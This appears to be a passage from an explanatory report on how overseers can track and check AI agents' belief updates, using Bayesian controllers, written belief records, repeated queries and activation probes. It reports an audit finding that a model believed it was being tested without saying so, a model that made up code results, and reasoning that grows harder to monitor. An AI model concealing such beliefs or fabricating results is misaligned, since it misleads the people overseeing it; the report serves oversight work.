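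new credence ∝ old credence × (probability of the message)^α

It calculates this for "pass" and for "fail" and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The exponent α is a reliability weight. Here is how it might go, with invented figures:

1. In the past, 60% of such code has passed, so the odds of passing start at 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
2. A safety checker finds nothing wrong. It finds nothing in 90% of passing code and 60% of failing code, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. With α = 1, the odds rise to 2.25, a credence of 0.69.
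3. A reviewing model approves the code. Of the code it approved in the past, 75% passed. Comparing this with the usual 60% gives a likelihood ratio of (0.75 / 0.60) / (0.25 / 0.40) = 2. The reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code and may share its blind spots, so the controller uses α = 0.5. The odds rise by a factor of only √2, to 3.18, a credence of 0.76.
4. Delivering code that fails would cost 10 and handing the job to a programmer would cost 3, so delivering now has an expected cost of 0.24 × 10, or about 2.4. Another checker would find a problem in 70% of failing code and 10% of passing code. If the controller called the programmer only when this checker found a problem, the expected cost would fall to about 1.4. The check is worth buying if it costs less than the difference, about 0.9.

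An overseer can recalculate each of these steps from a log, which nobody can do for an update inside a language model. The reliability weight is also an update slope. With α = 0.5, the controller under-reacts by design, and the overseer can look up by how much.

Correlated evidence is a serious problem for this design. Suppose the controller asks three copies of the reviewer, and all three approve. If it treats their approvals as independent, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the credence rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If the copies always make the same mistakes, the second and third approvals add no information, and the credence should be 0.75. Setting α to one third for each would correct this exactly, but would make the controller underweight the approvals if the reviewers were independent. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend estimating the dependence where possible and otherwise combining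 such evidence conservatively.

The likelihoods may be wrong, especially after someone updates one of the models. A new reviewer that writes more persuasively but approves more bad code would still count for a factor of 2 until the records reflected its errors. The researchers recommend continually comparing the controller's predictions with outcomes, and lowering the weights or calling in a person when the predictions get worse.

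One of their suggested formulas sets each source's weight by its total past loss, so a good source that the controller consults often can get a lower weight than a poor one that it rarely uses. A hundred calls with an average loss of 0.3 give a total loss of 30, while ten calls with an average loss of 0.6 give a total of only 6. Using the average loss instead would avoid this problem.

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss three alternatives to their proposal:

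- Developers could make the language model itself Bayesian, by keeping a probability distribution over its weights. This is very expensive and has not yet led to major improvements in training.
- Designers could rely on prompts and fixed workflows, as most do now. The researchers accept that these work well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that explicit probabilities would improve them.
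- Reinforcement learning and similar methods can learn good decisions by trial and error without any explicit credence. The researchers reply that explicit credences are useful when a system has to weigh the cost of more information against the risk of a mistake, or decide when to ask a person.

Experiments by others give the proposal mixed support. Before training, Gemma recommended the right flight 37% of the time. When Qiu and colleagues used an exact calculation to choose flights based on Gemma's stated beliefs, the figure rose to 48%. With the trained Qwen model, the same method did far worse than the model's own choices. The exact calculation also did worse than trained models with real people, because its assumptions about them were wrong. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that reasoned did about as well without external updating software as with it.

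A separate controller makes most sense for a narrow question, such as whether code will pass its tests or an invoice is fraudulent, when someone records the outcomes. It helps little in an open-ended negotiation, where nobody could list the hypotheses or check the likelihoods.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

An option that takes less work is to have the model write down its beliefs so that people can read them and the model can reuse them in later conversations. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that keeps a probability and a summary of the evidence, and rewrites both at every step. Its designers found that making the model explain each change encouraged coherent updating. They also stress that this is not technically Bayesian inference, because the model calculates no likelihoods and can change the probability by any amount.

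That agent still sees its whole history when it acts, so an overseer can't assume that its actions follow from the record. In *ABBEL* (2025), the model first updates its record from the latest result, then chooses an action from its instructions and the record alone. This makes the record much better evidence of what the action depends on. But anything the model fails to write down is lost, so a poor summary does more damage.

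The contents of the record matter as much as having one. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), agents did better with a record of where unseen objects might be than with a record of only what they had observed. *Belief Memory* (2026) keeps competing conclusions, each with a confidence level, so that the alternatives are still available when the agent acts. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each claim about a user with its evidence, scope and status. The status can show that the user corrected an error, changed their mind, or asked the assistant to stop using the information, which a probability alone can't show.

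A record for the invoice model might list a starting credence of 0.30, the changed bank details with their source and a likelihood ratio of 6, and a current credence of 0.72. If evidence of honesty arrives later, the model can update from 0.72 instead of treating fraud as established, the mistake that Goel and colleagues saw agents make with their own notes. Listing the evidence also prevents double counting. Without that list, a model that saw the same bank details in a second conversation could update on them again, from 0.72 to 0.94.

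The main objection to readable records is that the recorded belief may not be the one that guides the model. An overseer can test this by changing the recorded credence from 0.72 to 0.20 in a copy of the conversation and checking whether the model still holds the payment. Records also use tokens. *LAMB* (2026) keeps an agent's competing hypotheses as internal numbers instead of text, which saved tokens in a household simulation. A clerk couldn't read such a record, so designers who adopt this kind of memory to save money may make oversight harder.

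### Asking repeatedly and reading activations

In a long task, the overseer can also ask for the model's credence at regular intervals. It is best to ask in a side branch, as Qiu and colleagues did, so that the question doesn't become part of the working conversation. Asking four times and averaging the log odds halves the noise, if the errors are independent. The answers also show when the model has stopped responding to evidence. Each branch takes extra computation, because it has to process the conversation so far.

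Repeated questions can't reveal a belief that the model doesn't report, but a developer can look for one by comparing stated beliefs with those decoded from activations. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes usually recovered hidden facts better than models reported them, so a difference alone isn't a sign of concealment. The developer should first measure the usual gap on cases with known answers and then flag unusually large gaps, as with the fitted band for updates.

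AI companies have begun to use activations in this way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An evaluator who knew this would be less likely to assume that the model updates the same way in ordinary use.

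These descriptions are harder to use for checking whether a model follows Bayes' rule. A description such as "The model suspects a test" doesn't include a credence, so overseers can't calculate an update from it. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings by other methods. Other tools try to reveal the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report preliminary results in which an improved readout revealed these steps more reliably than earlier versions.

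*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such work priority because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

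For now, overseers would do better to treat a decoded belief as a reason to investigate than as a reason to block an action automatically. People who can only send the model messages have to rely on its stated beliefs, its choices and written records.

### What to show users

The clerk should see the probability the model states in the conversation where it does the work. For capable models, this one number predicts most of what a fuller set of questions would predict. The display is more useful if it also shows the earlier probability and the main evidence, for example "0.30 before the bank details, 0.72 after". A clerk who sees only 0.72 can't tell whether new evidence raised the probability or it was high from the start. If the model's answers vary between runs, the display should show a range.

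Token probabilities are a poor choice for this display. They can change greatly with the wording of the prompt, and *HabitusMem* warns that the ones it uses are not calibrated probabilities that a claim is true. Decoded beliefs are better shown only to specialists who know how the probe performs. A supplier on the other side of a negotiation may have no right to see any of these readings, since they would show which arguments most affect the model.

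Users also need some idea of how the model usually responds. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* reports that people who received no explanations predicted an AI classifier's answers by projecting their own beliefs onto it. Well-chosen examples of its behaviour improved their predictions. ("Bayesian teaching" there means choosing examples to show people, not training a model.) A company could similarly help new clerks predict a model's updates by showing them a few past invoices with the model's credence before and after each piece of evidence. Some examples should be surprising to the clerks, such as a case where strong evidence barely changed the model's credence.

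### When to let the model reason or run code

A model should reason before it gives a probability if the likelihoods are known and the problem is mostly calculation. If the answer requires a simulation, the model should be able to run code, and the overseer should check the log to confirm that the code ran, because one model that couldn't run code made up its results. For a routine question that the model answers thousands of times a day, an immediate answer corrected with a fitted profile may be good enough and uses much less computation.

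More reasoning is less clearly helpful when there is nothing to calculate, as with a moral dispute or a forecast based on a few news stories, because it can strengthen the model's starting belief. To check for this, the user can ask for a probability before and after the model reasons. If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.77 but the reasoning contains no new fact or calculation, the first answer may be more reliable. Users who want the model's independent view should ask for it before giving their own.

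The overseer can measure credences with reasoning on or off, but should use the same setting before and after the evidence. Suppose the invoice model gives an immediate credence of 0.50 after reading about the bank details, and someone then switches on reasoning and asks again. If the model answers 0.72, the change would look like a response to new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, even though only the setting had changed.
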